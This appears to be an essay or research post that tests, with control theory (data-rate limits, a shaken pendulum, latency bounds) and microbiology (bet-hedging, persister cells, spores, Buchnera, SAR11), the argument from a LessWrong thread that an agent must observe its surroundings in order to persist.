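However, the theorem guarantees only that the state stays within *some* finite range, and a system with a narrow viable set may need a tighter bound. Rungger and Zamani (2017), in *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems*, take a system with *a* equal to 0.5, disturbances of up to 3, and a viable set from −4 to 4. Deviations fade, so the data rate required by the theorem is zero. But without control, the state can get as far as 6 from zero. Rungger and Zamani show that a controller whose actions can be at most 1 in either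 direction needs one bit a minute to keep the state in the viable set. It can use that bit to push the state towards zero from whichever side it is on.

They also prove a general minimum that depends on the width of the viable set. For one variable and disturbances of up to 1, it is log₂(aw/(w − 1)) bits a minute, or zero if that is negative. This is because the range of possible states grows, the next disturbance widens it further, and it must still fit inside the viable set. The table gives figures for a viable set from −4 to 4.

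| *a* | Furthest from zero if left alone | Bits a minute to stay within some range | Bits a minute to stay within 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | at least 0.26 |
| 1.2 | no limit | at least 0.26 | at least 0.68 |
| 1.5 | no limit | at least 0.58 | at least 1 |
| 2 | no limit | at least 1 | at least 1.42 |

The second row is the important one for step 3. A system that always drifts back towards safety can still need feedback if it drifts back too slowly, although people sometimes describe these results as if only unstable systems needed it.

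If disturbances have no maximum size, no fixed range is safe, but a controller can still keep the *typical* size of the state bounded. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that each minute's message must have at least ⌊a⌋ + 1 possible values, where ⌊a⌋ is *a* rounded down, and that this many is enough. One yes-or-no reading a minute is therefore enough when *a* is at least 1 but less than 2. In their scheme, the reading usually shows which side of zero the state is on. Every so often it shows instead whether the state is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops acting and searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the state. The controller needs a memory because the same "yes" means different things at different times.

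The minimum also depends on how unpredictable the disturbances are. Sahai and Mitter mention a system with *a* equal to 4 whose disturbances are always +1 or −1. The usual minimum would be 2 bits a minute, but 1 is enough if the controller knows where the system started, because it then only needs to learn which of the two disturbances occurred each minute.

### When the sensor is the bottleneck

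The data-rate theorem covers a communication problem in which a sensor measures the state perfectly and then sends the controller a short message. In many systems, the sensor itself loses information because it is noisy or because its readings stop rising beyond a certain point. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* that the same minimum applies to these systems.

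They assume that the system is linear, that the controller's action adds to the state, and that the controller doesn't know the starting state exactly. They also assume that each sensor reading depends only on the present state, possibly with noise. They count only the information in each reading that earlier readings didn't supply. If the controller keeps the average squared state bounded, the readings must supply at least log₂ a bits per step in the long run.

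The proof is a piece of bookkeeping. Let h be the controller's uncertainty about the state, measured as an entropy, just before a reading. From one step to the next,

new h = old h + log₂ a − information in the reading

The growth of deviations adds log₂ a to h, and the reading subtracts the information it carries. The action doesn't change h, because the controller can account for its own action. If the state stays bounded, h has an upper limit, so in the long run the readings must offset the growth. Independent disturbances only add uncertainty, so the minimum still holds when they are present.

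Showing that a given amount of information is *enough* is harder. Li and colleagues prove it only for systems without continuing disturbances, and under extra conditions on how the uncertainty behaves. Their proof also requires more than log₂ a bits if the controller's uncertainty is shaped very differently from a bell curve. This extra requirement disappears when the sensor reports the state plus bell-shaped noise.

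To apply their formula for that kind of sensor to the one-variable system, let *a* be 2, and let the disturbances and the sensor noise both be bell-shaped with a variance (the average squared deviation) of 1. Each reading then supplies 1.19 bits, a little over the minimum of 1. If the sensor noise instead has a variance of 100, each reading still supplies just over 1 bit, because the controller's uncertainty before a reading grows until even a crude measurement is informative. The controller's typical error is then about 17, compared with about 2 for the better sensor. Both systems are stable in the sense of the theorem, but a system that dies at 4 could not survive long with the worse sensor.

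All of these readings are of the system's own state. As with Ashby's occasional feedback loop, the controller can succeed without sensing anything outside the system. The results therefore support a weaker claim than step 3's claim that the agent observes its surroundings.

### A pendulum that stands upright without feedback

A rigid pendulum balanced upside down is unstable in the same way as the broom on a palm, but it stays upright if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough. The motor keeps a fixed rhythm whichever way the pendulum leans. *Optimal dynamical stabilization* (2025) cites a 1908 paper on this effect by A. Stephenson and a 1951 paper by the physicist Pyotr Kapitza, after whom the effect is usually named. The 2025 paper also cites 1965 experiments by J. Bogdanoff and S. Citron in which the shaking was random.

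The shaking works because its effect depends on the lean. When the pivot accelerates upwards, it tips a leaning pendulum further over, and when it accelerates downwards, it tips the pendulum back towards upright. Neither effect acts on a perfectly upright pendulum. The two effects would cancel if the lean stayed constant, but the shaking also makes the pendulum tremble. It leans slightly more during the part of the cycle that straightens it and slightly less during the part that tips it over, so the straightening effect is stronger on average. *Interfacial fluid instabilities and Kapitsa pendula* (2015) describes the result as an effective potential, in which the upright position can become the bottom of a dip instead of the top of a hill.

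According to the equations in *Asymptotically Stable Non-Falling Solutions of the Kapitza-Whitney Pendulum* (Polekhin, 2022), a pendulum whose pivot is shaken very fast stays upright only if the pivot's top speed exceeds the speed an object would reach by falling the length of the pendulum. For a 10-centimetre pendulum this is 1.4 metres a second, which a motor can reach by moving the pivot one centimetre either way about 22 times a second. When this condition is met and there is friction, small deviations from upright die out.

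In the one-variable system, the action adds to the state. The shaking instead changes the factor that multiplies it, roughly as if the rule were

next state = (a + action) × present state + disturbance

If *a* is 2, a constant action of −1.5 turns it into 0.5, and the system is safe as long as that action continues. The data-rate theorem and the result of Li and colleagues don't apply to such a system, because both assume the action is added to the state. Touchette and Lloyd's bound does apply, but its blind term is now above zero. They noted in 2000 that a controller with such contracting actions would not need information.

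The pendulum is therefore a counterexample to the claim that an unstable system has to observe in order to persist, but a fragile one. Shaking keeps a pendulum up only if it starts close enough to upright. For a pendulum starting at rest, Polekhin's averaged equation puts the limit at 60 degrees from upright when the pivot moves √2 times as fast as the minimum needed to stabilize it. *Dynamics of a system of coupled inverted pendula with vertical forcing* (2018) finds that the safe range is widest at particular strengths and frequencies of shaking. Polekhin also found that a pendulum settles into a small sway when a weak, regular sideways force is added. If that force is strong, a motion that is stable at one strength of shaking can become unstable at a greater one. Someone therefore has to match the shaking to the pendulum and its surroundings beforehand.

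### The exact condition

For the one-variable system with an action that adds to the state, it is possible to say exactly when observation is necessary. Suppose the system starts at zero and must survive for T minutes against every possible sequence of disturbances. Each disturbance can lie anywhere within D of a predictable value. Without observation, the possible states end up spread over a distance

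D × (1 + a + a² + … + aᵀ⁻¹)

on either side of the centre, and blind action can only move the centre. A controller that measures the state perfectly before each action, responds without delay and can act strongly enough reduces this distance to D. Observation therefore makes the difference between persisting and failing exactly when

D ≤ w < D × (1 + a + a² + … + aᵀ⁻¹)

If w is less than D, a single disturbance can be fatal and observation doesn't help. If w is at least as large as the right-hand side, a blind schedule is enough. With D = 1 and w = 4, a system with *a* = 2 needs to observe if it must last at least three minutes. The threshold is five minutes when *a* is 0.9 or 1, and a system with *a* = 0.5 never needs to observe.

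Other systems rarely allow such a simple formula, but the condition has the same form. Observation is necessary when every schedule of actions fixed in advance would fail for some starting state and sequence of disturbances that could occur, while a rule that uses observations would survive them all. Where some risk is acceptable, "fail" means failing more often than that risk allows. Step 3 holds for systems that meet this condition, but a system does not necessarily meet it just because its environment varies and its viable set is limited.

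## Organisms that persist with little or no observation

The condition at the end of the last section applies to a single system, which can follow only one blind schedule at a time. Some populations of organisms persist where any single schedule would eventually fail, because their members follow different schedules at the same time.

### Bet-hedging

In many desert annuals, which live for one season, only some of the seeds germinate each year, and the rest stay dormant in the soil. If every seed germinated, a dry year could wipe out a plant's whole line. In 1966 the ecologist Dan Cohen calculated what fraction should germinate when the seeds have no cue about what kind of year is coming.

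Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. A seed that germinates leaves ten seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while a dormant seed has an 80 per cent chance of surviving to the next year. If 90 per cent of the seeds germinate, the population multiplies by 9.08 in a good year and by 0.08 in a bad one. The plant eventually dies out, even though the average of the two is 4.58, because growth multiplies from year to year. One good year and one bad year together leave 9.08 × 0.08 = 0.73 times as many seeds as before. The best fraction to germinate is about 46 per cent. The population then multiplies by 5 in a good year and by 0.43 in a bad one, and typically grows by 47 per cent a year. Biologists use the term *bet-hedging* for a strategy like this, in which a lineage grows less in good years but survives the bad ones.

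Bacteria do something similar. In 2004 Nathalie Balaban and colleagues watched individual *E. coli* cells before, during and after a dose of antibiotic. The survivors included cells that had been growing very slowly, or not at all, before the dose. The review *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* puts these *persister cells* at 0.0001 per cent of a fast-growing population, or about a thousand in a billion. A population grown from one persister contains the same share of persisters as any other, so they are not resistant mutants. If the drug kills everything else, a thousand survivors can become a billion again in 20 doublings.

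Some persisters form in response to conditions, for instance when a crowded culture runs out of food. The biophysicists Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler noted in 2005 that experiments had found no sign of direct sensing in the rest, but had not completely ruled it out.

### How much a signal is worth

*The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (Rivoire and Leibler, 2010) analyses a general model of such populations. In its simplest version, the environment in each generation is hot or cold with equal probability, and each cell is either a hot type or a cold type. A cell whose type matches the environment leaves m offspring on average, and a cell whose type doesn't match dies.

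If a fraction f of the cells are of the hot type, one hot and one cold generation together multiply the population by m² × f × (1 − f). This is largest when f is one half, so the best blind strategy is an even split. The population is then multiplied by m/2 in every generation. With m = 4 it doubles every generation, although no cell senses anything. With m = 1.8 it shrinks by 10 per cent a generation. Rivoire and Leibler cite a theorem that a population whose long-run growth rate is negative is certain to die out, whatever its initial size.

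Now suppose all the cells receive the same signal about the coming condition. If growth is measured in doublings per generation,

best growth = log₂ m − entropy of the condition given the signal

The engineer John Kelly found the same formula in 1956 for a gambler who bets on horse races and reinvests the winnings. With m = 1.8, the first term is 0.85. The uncertainty starts at 1 bit, so the signal has to supply at least 0.15 bits to stop the population from shrinking. A signal that is right about 73 per cent of the time is enough.

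The population still has to hedge. When the signal indicates heat, the best response is for 73 per cent of the cells to become the hot type and 27 per cent the cold type. If every cell followed the signal, the first wrong signal would kill them all.

Hedging becomes unnecessary if each cell has its own sensor and the sensors make errors independently, because the errors keep the population mixed. If each sensor is right 73 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of the cells are the right type in *every* generation, and the population multiplies by 0.73 × m. The table gives the growth factor per generation for m = 1.8.

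| Signal is right | All cells share one signal | Each cell has its own signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 73% | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 90% | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.80 |

If each cell has its own sensor, an accuracy of 56 per cent is enough to stop the decline. Each cell then gets only about 0.01 bits of information, but growth improves as much as it would with 0.15 bits of shared information. Rivoire and Leibler point out that this exceeds the limit one would expect from Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a signal can improve growth by no more than its mutual information with the environment. The limit fails because it applies to the signal one cell receives, whereas the population receives a great many signals, which together identify the condition almost perfectly.

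A population can also gain information without sensors, through the deaths of mismatched cells. Suppose the condition stays the same from one generation to the next 73 per cent of the time. Only cells that matched the last condition survive, so a survivor's type records what that condition was. If 73 per cent of the daughters keep their mother's type and the rest switch, the population with m = 1.8 holds steady, as it did with the shared signal.

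This is an exception to step 3 for the lineage, but hardly for the individual cell. When m is 4, the population doubles every generation even though half of its cells die. Those cells would have survived if they could have observed the coming condition and changed type. If "agent" means the individual, as the wording of the argument suggests, their deaths are what step 3 predicts. For the lineage, even perfect observation that uses no resources prevents extinction only when m is between 1 and 2. Below 1 the lineage dies out even with such observation, and above 2 it grows without any.

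The gap between blind and perfectly informed growth is exactly 1 bit here because a mismatched cell always dies. In the desert example, perfect forecasts would raise typical growth from 47 to 183 per cent a year, a difference of 0.94 bits. This is 0.06 bits smaller because dormant seeds survive good years, even though germinating would have been better. Rivoire and Leibler prove that when some mismatched individuals survive, the entropy of the environment is only an upper limit on the growth lost to uncertainty. *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* applies the same theory to the choice between germinating and staying dormant.

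### The cost of sensing

A sensor takes energy and material to build and run, so suppose it reduces m by a fraction c. A shared signal that is right 73 per cent of the time increases growth by a factor of 1.11, so the sensor gives a net benefit only if c is below about 10 per cent. With m = 4, a population would grow faster without the sensor if c were higher than that. With m = 1.8, the sensor only just stops the population's decline when c is zero, and with any higher c the population again declines towards extinction. With a perfect sensor, c could be as high as 44 per cent before the population declined.

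Kussell and Leibler calculated the value of sensing when each condition lasts for many generations. In their model, cells that cannot sense their environment switch type at random. The best rate for switching from one type to another is the probability that the second type's condition comes next, divided by the average duration of the present condition. If droughts last 50 generations on average and rain always follows, one drought-type cell in 50 should switch to the rain type each generation. Cells don't have to measure this duration, because natural selection favours lineages whose switching rates happen to be close to the best rate.

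They compared the best blind switchers with cells that sense the new condition and switch in response. When all conditions last equally long on average, sensing is worthwhile if it slows growth by less than

[1 + ln(Δτ/2) − ln(1 + Δ/H) + I] / τ

Here τ is the average duration of a condition, Δ is the difference in growth rate between the right type and the wrong one, H is the rate at which sensing cells switch, and I is the entropy of which condition comes next. Suppose that two conditions alternate (so I is zero), that the wrong type neither grows nor dies, and that sensing cells switch at once. A sensor is then worth having if it lowers the growth rate by less than 21 per cent when conditions last 20 generations, 3.8 per cent when they last 200, and 0.5 per cent when they last 2,000. The limit falls because the sensor slows growth all the time but helps only when conditions change. A sensor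 is worth more when there are many possible conditions and the next is hard to predict, and less when the cell responds slowly.

Experiments support parts of this theory. In 2008 Murat Acar and colleagues engineered two strains of yeast that switched at random between two states, each suited to a different growth medium. The strain that switched quickly grew better when the medium changed often, and the strain that switched slowly grew better when it changed rarely. This fits the prediction that switching rates should match how often the environment changes. A separate yeast experiment on sensing put normal cells in competition with a strain that responded differently to changes of sugar. The two grew equally well on a constant diet, but the normal cells grew better when the sugar alternated between glucose and galactose. Neither experiment put randomly switching cells in competition with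 cells that sense their environment.

Organisms can combine the two strategies. *Shifting Sugars and Shifting Paradigms* places them at opposite ends of a spectrum and notes that yeast uses both. *Different Levels of Catabolite Repression Optimize Growth in Stable and Variable Environments* describes yeast mutants growing on a mixture of glucose and maltose. The genes for digesting maltose were fully on in some cells and off or partly on in others, and new buds inherited their mother cell's state. The paper calls this "stochastic sensing".

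When genetically identical yeast cells are switched completely from glucose to maltose, a substantial share may stop growing for the rest of the experiment. *Phenotypic heterogeneity in lag reflects an evolutionarily stable bet-hedging strategy* models this as a hedge, because cells that adapt quickly to maltose may grow less well on glucose. In the model, the best strategy never needs more than two types of cell, even when a continuous range of types is available.

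### Spores and other dormant forms

An organism can also persist by reducing the effect of disturbances, as a tortoise does with its shell. When food runs out, the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can turn into a spore with a tough coat, a nearly dry core and almost no metabolism. The spore can survive years of drought and starvation, and heat that would quickly kill a growing cell. In terms of the one-variable system, the spore has a much wider viable set than a growing cell, and its state barely changes.

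A dormant spore is almost as inactive as a rock, but entering and leaving dormancy both depend on observation. Forming a spore takes hours and uses resources, so a cell that starts too early falls behind its neighbours and one that starts too late may not finish. *A census of membrane-bound and intracellular signal transduction proteins in bacteria* (Galperin, 2005) notes that some of the sensor proteins inside these bacteria help control spore formation. To leave dormancy, the spore relies on receptors that bind nutrients such as the amino acid alanine. A spore with no such trigger could survive for a very long time without ever producing another cell.

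Some dormant forms need no separate trigger to wake. When the moss around it dries out, a tardigrade (an animal about a millimetre long or less) contracts and loses nearly all its water. Many species survive this only if they dry slowly enough to prepare. But when the water returns, it restarts the animal's chemistry directly, so the change that makes waking safe also causes it. Persister cells can even enter and leave dormancy at random, though some of them will wake while the antibiotic is still there.

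Dormancy is therefore an exception to step 3 over a limited period. A spore that survives the winter has persisted without observing or acting during it. But dormant forms don't last for ever, and they don't usually reproduce. In the desert example, a plant whose seeds never germinated would lose 20 per cent of them every year.

### Byrnes's organism

In the LessWrong thread, Steven Byrnes objected by imagining a species of bacterium in an extremely uniform and stable environment. The species would eventually evolve to have no machinery for observing or learning about its surroundings, but it would still regulate its interior and reproduce. Byrnes argued that it would be odd to exclude such a bacterium from a theory whose basic assumptions seem to be little more than that organisms maintain themselves.

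The objection counts against the general claim that started the exchange, that an agent must be able to observe and learn about its environment to persist. It does not affect the inference from steps 1 and 2 to step 3, because step 1 is false in this environment. In another discussion, Byrnes conceded that a perfectly uniform environment is unrealistic and said that the organism only has to be possible in principle. Still, one can check whether real microbes lose their senses as their surroundings become more stable.

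Galperin searched the genomes of 167 species of bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled microbes, for seven classes of signalling protein. The number of these proteins grew roughly as the square of genome size, but microbes in stable environments often had very few. *Mannheimia succiniproducens*, which lives in the constant, nutrient-rich surroundings of a cow's rumen, had 7. *Sulfolobus solfataricus*, an archaeon that lives in hot, acidic conditions, had 9 among its 2,977 proteins. The freshwater bacterium *Synechocystis*, whose genome is only about a fifth larger than that of *Sulfolobus*, has 46 proteins of one class alone.

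However, *Wolinella succinogenes* also lives in the rumen, and it had the most signalling proteins of any species in the census relative to its genome size. A stable habitat evidently allows a microbe to lose its sensors but doesn't force it to. The census also left out the simplest regulators, single proteins that both detect a molecule and switch genes on or off. Galperin cites work showing that most bacterial signalling systems are of this kind. *Sulfolobus* may therefore have more ways of sensing than its count of 9 suggests.

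The bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola* has lived inside the cells of aphids for perhaps 150 to 200 million years. The aphid supplies food and shelter, and the bacterium makes amino acids that the aphid can't get from plant sap. Brinza, Calevro and Charles (2013), in *Genomic analysis of the regulatory elements*, examined five strains with genomes of 416,000 to 641,000 DNA letters, compared with about 4.6 million in its relative *E. coli*. They listed 19 regulatory proteins across the strains, several of which mainly fold or coil the DNA. Only two of the six sigma factors remained. These proteins direct the gene-reading machinery to different sets of genes. *Buchnera* has none of the two-part sensor systems that most bacteria use to detect changes around them, and it can no longer make the molecule that signals starvation in *E. coli*.

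These losses fit Byrnes's prediction, but constant surroundings are not the only explanation. *Buchnera* has lost most of its other genes too, partly because small, isolated populations accumulate damaging mutations by chance. Brinza and colleagues also point out that it has lost most of its pathways for breaking down nutrients, which are the more heavily regulated kind in *E. coli*. The review *Evolution and ontogeny of bacteriocytes in insects* suggests that small RNA molecules have taken over some of the regulation the missing proteins once did.

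*Buchnera* is also a weak counterexample because edbs restricted the argument to things that last without help. *Buchnera* cannot live outside the aphid, which finds food and escapes the cold for it.

SAR11 bacteria are a better example because they live freely in seawater, without a host to look after them. They survive on very few nutrients and are among the most abundant organisms on Earth. According to *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs*, only about 0.1 per cent of their protein-coding genes, or one or two out of roughly 1,350, appear to be under transcriptional control, meaning that the cell adjusts how often it copies them into RNA. Other work on SAR11 suggests that this figure is slightly too low, and it leaves out other kinds of control. *Phosphoproteomics reveals essential regulatory roles of phosphorylation in marine oligotrophic bacteria* reports that bacteria of this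 kind also regulate themselves by attaching phosphate groups to finished proteins. Even so, SAR11 survives with far less regulation than most free-living bacteria.

### Sensing the inside

All of these microbes still observe in the broad sense used here, which includes readings of a system's own state. *Proteome Remodeling in Response to Sulfur Limitation in “Candidatus Pelagibacter ubique”* found that a SAR11 strain acts blindly when it takes up sulfur, making the machinery for this all the time, whether or not sulfur is scarce. But the strain controls how much of the sulfur-containing amino acid methionine it makes. It does this with riboswitches, stretches of RNA that change shape when they bind a particular small molecule, in this case one that the cell makes from methionine. When the supply of this molecule inside the cell falls, the cell uses three genes to make more of the enzymes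 that produce methionine.

*Buchnera* has kept internal sensors too. In *E. coli*, the enzyme AlaS switches off its own gene in response to the level of alanine in the cell, and it may do the same in *Buchnera*. Another enzyme coils the DNA more or less tightly depending on how much energy the cell has, which affects which genes are active. Brinza and colleagues suggest that such enzymes may compensate for the missing sensors. *Buchnera* also has a channel from a family of pressure valves, according to *A Genomic Reappraisal of Symbiotic Function in the Aphid/Buchnera Symbiosis*. In other bacteria, one such protein serves as sensor, controller and actuator, with no memory. It opens when the membrane stretches and lets dissolved substances out before the cell bursts.

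A cell has good reason to keep such devices even in a constant environment, because its own chemistry uses up some substances and produces others, and small imbalances can build up. The data-rate theorem implies that a system whose deviations grow needs measurements of its own state, even if its surroundings are calm. Byrnes's organism might therefore still have to observe itself after losing every sensor that monitors its surroundings, and Byrnes allowed for this by letting it regulate its interior. The objection refutes the claim that an agent must observe its surroundings, but does not settle whether an agent could persist without observing anything.

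The census doesn't clearly support the expectation that microbes in stable environments lose their outward sensors before their inward ones. In parasites with only a handful of signalling proteins, most of those that remain sit in the cell membrane, where they could detect conditions outside. Galperin warns against inferring too much from their position, because some membrane proteins measure the cell's internal pressure, while some proteins deep inside the cell respond to light or oxygen that comes in from outside.

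An internal reading can also carry information about the outside world. Viñuelas, Febvay and colleagues (2011), in *Multimodal dynamic response of the Buchnera aphidicola pLeu plasmid*, fed aphids artificial diets with different amounts of the amino acid leucine. Within 12 hours of a switch to a leucine-free diet, *Buchnera* had increased the activity of its leucine-producing genes. Measured over seven days, leucine production was 194 per cent higher than on the normal diet, although the change in gene activity had faded by then. On diets with extra leucine, production fell by an average of 48 per cent. *Buchnera* cannot sense the plant sap directly, but the sap affects the aphid, and the aphid affects the chemistry inside the bacterium, so the bacterium can respond to a change in the aphid's diet by detecting only changes within itself.

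## What time lag adds

*Buchnera* took up to 12 hours to respond when its aphid's diet lost leucine. In the one-variable system, the controller has so far measured the state and acted on it within the same minute. Step 4 depends on dropping that simplification. It is the claim that even a purely reactive agent must act as if it were making inferences, because the time between receiving an observation and needing to act on it varies.

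That wording describes advance notice, but the gloss edbs added suggests latency, which raises a different problem. Latency means the observation is out of date by the time the action takes effect, so the controller has to allow for what has happened since. With advance notice, the observation arrives before there is anything to do about it, so something has to store it until then.

### Acting on old readings

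Suppose the controller sees the state d minutes late but is otherwise as capable as possible. It measures perfectly, remembers everything and can act with any strength. The system starts at zero, and the disturbances lie between −1 and 1.

For the first d + 1 minutes, every reading the controller receives describes the system before any disturbance has affected it. Its actions are therefore the same whatever the disturbances are. Imagine two copies of the system, one pushed by +1 every minute and the other by −1. After d + 1 minutes they are 2 × (1 + a + … + aᵈ) apart, so at least one of them is this far from zero:

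1 + a + a² + … + aᵈ

No controller can guarantee a smaller error. The sum equals the spread of a blind system after d + 1 minutes, because a controller with latency d is always blind to the last d + 1 disturbances. The table gives the sum for several systems.

| Latency in minutes | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.9 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.2 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.2 | 3 |
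| 2 | 1.75 | 2.71 | 3 | 3.64 | 7 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 3.44 | 4 | 5.37 | 15 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 4.10 | 5 | 7.44 | 31 |

With a viable set from −4 to 4, the system with *a* = 1.2 tolerates a latency of two minutes but not three. The system with *a* = 0.9 fails at four minutes, even though its deviations fade. Latency never endangers the system with *a* = 0.5, which is safe without a controller.

Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, state a more general result that also covers coarse actions and advance notice. Suppose the action can take only N different values. The smallest error a controller can guarantee is then

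1 + a + … + aᵈ + aᵈ⁺¹/(N − a)

provided that N is greater than *a*. With no latency, this reduces to the earlier formula for a controller that receives one of N messages a minute. Latency makes coarseness more expensive, because the errors of a coarse action also grow while the controller waits. When *a* is 1.2 and there is no latency, two possible actions are enough to keep the state within 4 of zero. With a latency of two minutes, four possible actions give a worst case of 4.26, which is too much, and eight give 3.89.

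In the same result, each minute of warning about a disturbance cancels one minute of latency. If the warning covers the whole delay, the controller can have its action ready when the disturbance arrives, and the only remaining error comes from coarse actions. With *a* = 1.2 and eight possible actions, that error is 1/(8 − 1.2), or about 0.15. Without warning, even a perfect controller can't reduce its error below 1.

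### Working out the present from the past

To reach the bound, a controller with latency has to use more than its latest reading. It knows the state d minutes ago and what it has done since, so it can estimate the present state:

estimate = aᵈ × old reading + aᵈ⁻¹ × first action since + … + latest action

Its action is then −*a* times the estimate. This cancels everything except the disturbances it has not yet had time to observe, and their combined effect is at most 1 + *a* + … + *a*ᵈ, which equals the bound. Memory and calculation can therefore remove all the harm caused by latency except what no controller could remove.

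Suppose *a* is 1.2, the latency is two minutes and the latest reading is 2. Since that reading, the controller has applied an action of −1 twice. Without those actions, the deviation would have grown to 2.88. The first has reduced it by 1.2 and the second by 1, so the estimate of the current deviation is 0.68 and the right action is about −0.82. A controller that did not account for its own actions would respond to a deviation of 2.88 with an action of −3.46, and push the system to −2.64. People make the same mistake when they keep turning the tap of a slow shower and then scald themselves.

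In 1957, the control engineer Otto Smith proposed a controller based on this idea for industrial processes with long delays. His *Smith predictor* ran a simulation alongside the real process. In an unstable system, where deviations grow, small differences between the simulation and the process grow too, so such a system needs a version that starts again from each new reading, as the formula above does.

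Robots estimate their position in a similar way when they start from a known place and add up their own movements. The textbook section *2.4 Acting with Reasoning* describes this method, called dead reckoning, and its weakness: wheels slip or are slightly the wrong size, and the errors accumulate until the estimate is useless. The predictor avoids this fate because it only ever has to reckon across d minutes. But it does need to know *a* and the effect of its actions. A controller that takes *a* to be 1.1 when it is really 1.2 expects a deviation of 1 to become 1.6 in five minutes, whereas it becomes 2.5. (Whether this knowledge amounts to a model of the system is a question about regulators in general, and latency alone does not answer it.)

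Li, Sarma and colleagues (2023), in *Internal feedback in the cortical perception-action loop enables fast and accurate behavior*, analysed the task of keeping a hand on a moving object when the sensor is one step late. Their best controller sends a signal from the part that acts back to the part that senses, and subtracts from each reading what the controller already expected. This leaves only the latest disturbance that the sensor has registered. The controller acts on that alone and reaches the bound of 1 + a without storing a list of past actions.

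Li, Sarma and colleagues suggest that slow nerves are one reason why brains have so many connections running from motor areas back towards the senses. Far more neurons run from the primary visual cortex back to the relay station that feeds it than run forwards. The mathematics shows that such connections would help an animal with slow nerves, but it is weaker evidence about what the connections are for. Li, Sarma and colleagues also give them other functions, such as directing attention.

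### How far a memoryless rule can go

Step 4 is about a purely reactive agent, which can't keep a record of its actions. The simplest rule for such an agent is to act by −k times the latest reading, where k is a fixed number. With a latency of d minutes, the state then follows

next state = a × present state − k × state d minutes ago + disturbance

If k is too small, it does not overcome the growth of deviations. If k is too large, the controller keeps correcting deviations that it has already corrected, and the state swings further each time. There is a value of k between these extremes if and only if

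a < 1 + 1/d

To see why, ignore the disturbances and look for patterns in which the state is multiplied by the same factor z every minute. Substituting such a pattern into the rule gives

zᵈ⁺¹ − a zᵈ + k = 0

The system settles down only if every solution, including the complex ones, is smaller than 1 in size. By the Gauss–Lucas theorem, the zeros of a polynomial's derivative lie inside the region that the polynomial's own zeros enclose. Here the derivative has a zero at ad/(d + 1), whatever k is. If all the solutions are smaller than 1 in size, ad/(d + 1) must be too, so *a* is below 1 + 1/d. Conversely, when *a* is at least 1 and below that limit, the system settles down if k is slightly larger than a − 1.

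When *a* is 1.2, the limit allows latencies of up to four minutes. At five minutes, no choice of k stabilises the system, but a predictor still holds it within 9.93 of zero. Li, Sarma and colleagues found the limit for a one-step latency in their simulations, where tracking without the internal signal became impossible as *a* approached 2.

A stable system can also leave its viable set if that set is narrow. With *a* = 1.2 and a latency of one minute, the best k for a proportional rule is about 0.5, and the worst disturbances still drive the state about 4.5 from zero, outside the viable range of −4 to 4. A predictor keeps the state within that range even at a latency of two minutes.

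The limit applies only to memoryless rules that multiply the reading by a constant. When *a* = 2 and the latency is one minute, no such rule works, but a different memoryless rule does. It sets the action to 48 minus four times the reading if the reading is above 4, and to −20 otherwise. Starting from 8, with a previous state of −4, an undisturbed system alternates between 8 and −4 forever. With disturbances, the state is between 5 and 11 one minute and between −11 and 3 the next.

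The two ranges never overlap, so a reading above 4 shows which half of the cycle the system was in, and therefore which action the controller took in the meantime. The system's position thus replaces the memory that the controller lacks. This method requires a much larger viable set, because the state gets as far as 11 from zero, whereas a predictor would hold it within 3. The same construction works for any *a* and any latency, if the viable set is wide enough and the system starts in the right cycle.

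A reactive system can survive lag if deviations fade quickly enough, if the lag is short enough for a crude correction, or if the system has room to record its actions in its own state. Otherwise, lag forces a controller to remember. A controller that remembers also behaves as though it were estimating something it can't see, which is the most favourable reading of step 4. But step 4 claims that the lag varies, and a constant lag is enough to produce this behaviour.

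### Observations that come early

With advance notice, the system receives all the information it needs, but before it needs to act. Suppose the only disturbance is an occasional push of +6, the viable set runs from −4 to 4, and a one-minute signal arrives three minutes before each push. A controller that remembers the signal can wait three minutes and then apply −6 to cancel the push.

A memoryless controller can't use the earlier signal to choose its action when the push arrives. By then the signal has gone, and the controller's latest observation is the same as it would be if there were no push. If two situations look identical now but call for different actions, a memoryless controller gets at least one of them wrong. It can only respond while the signal is present and rely on something else to preserve the effect of that response until the push arrives.

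Sometimes the system's own state can do that. When *a* is 1, deviations neither fade nor grow, so the controller can apply an action of −3 as soon as the signal arrives and leave the state at −3 until the push moves it to 3. When *a* is 0.5, most of an early action's effect fades before the push. For enough of the effect to remain, the controller would have to apply an action of −16, which would take the system far outside its viable set. Similarly, heating a house with heavy brick walls in the afternoon helps keep it warm through a cold night, but a canvas tent would lose the heat from the same stove within minutes.

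The surroundings can store the signal too. A dark cloud usually stays in view until the rain starts, so an animal that shelters whenever it sees one doesn't need to remember it. The argument establishes that information has to be stored *somewhere* from the signal until the action, whether in the controller, the rest of the body or the world outside. Discussing rocks, edbs made the related point that a thing must be able to be in many different states to take in and hold information.

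The amount of storage needed depends on how often signals come. If a signal may or may not arrive each minute, and each push follows its signal by exactly n minutes, the system has to record whether a signal arrived in each of the last n minutes, which takes n bits. A row of n relays, each passing its setting to the next once a minute, would be enough. A slow chain of chemical reactions can delay a response in much the same way, and it doesn't weigh evidence any more than the relays do.

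### When the lag varies

Variation in latency matters less than step 4 suggests, because the controller can turn a variable latency into a constant one. Suppose readings take between zero and three minutes to reach the controller, and each carries a timestamp from the sensor. The controller can hold each reading in a buffer until the reading is exactly three minutes old, and then use it.

Giving up fresher readings in this way is wasteful on average, but it does not make the worst case any worse. If the newest available reading is ever three minutes old, the controller has no information about the last four disturbances at that moment, and the bound for a three-minute latency applies. With *a* = 1.2, that bound is 5.37 with or without the buffer.

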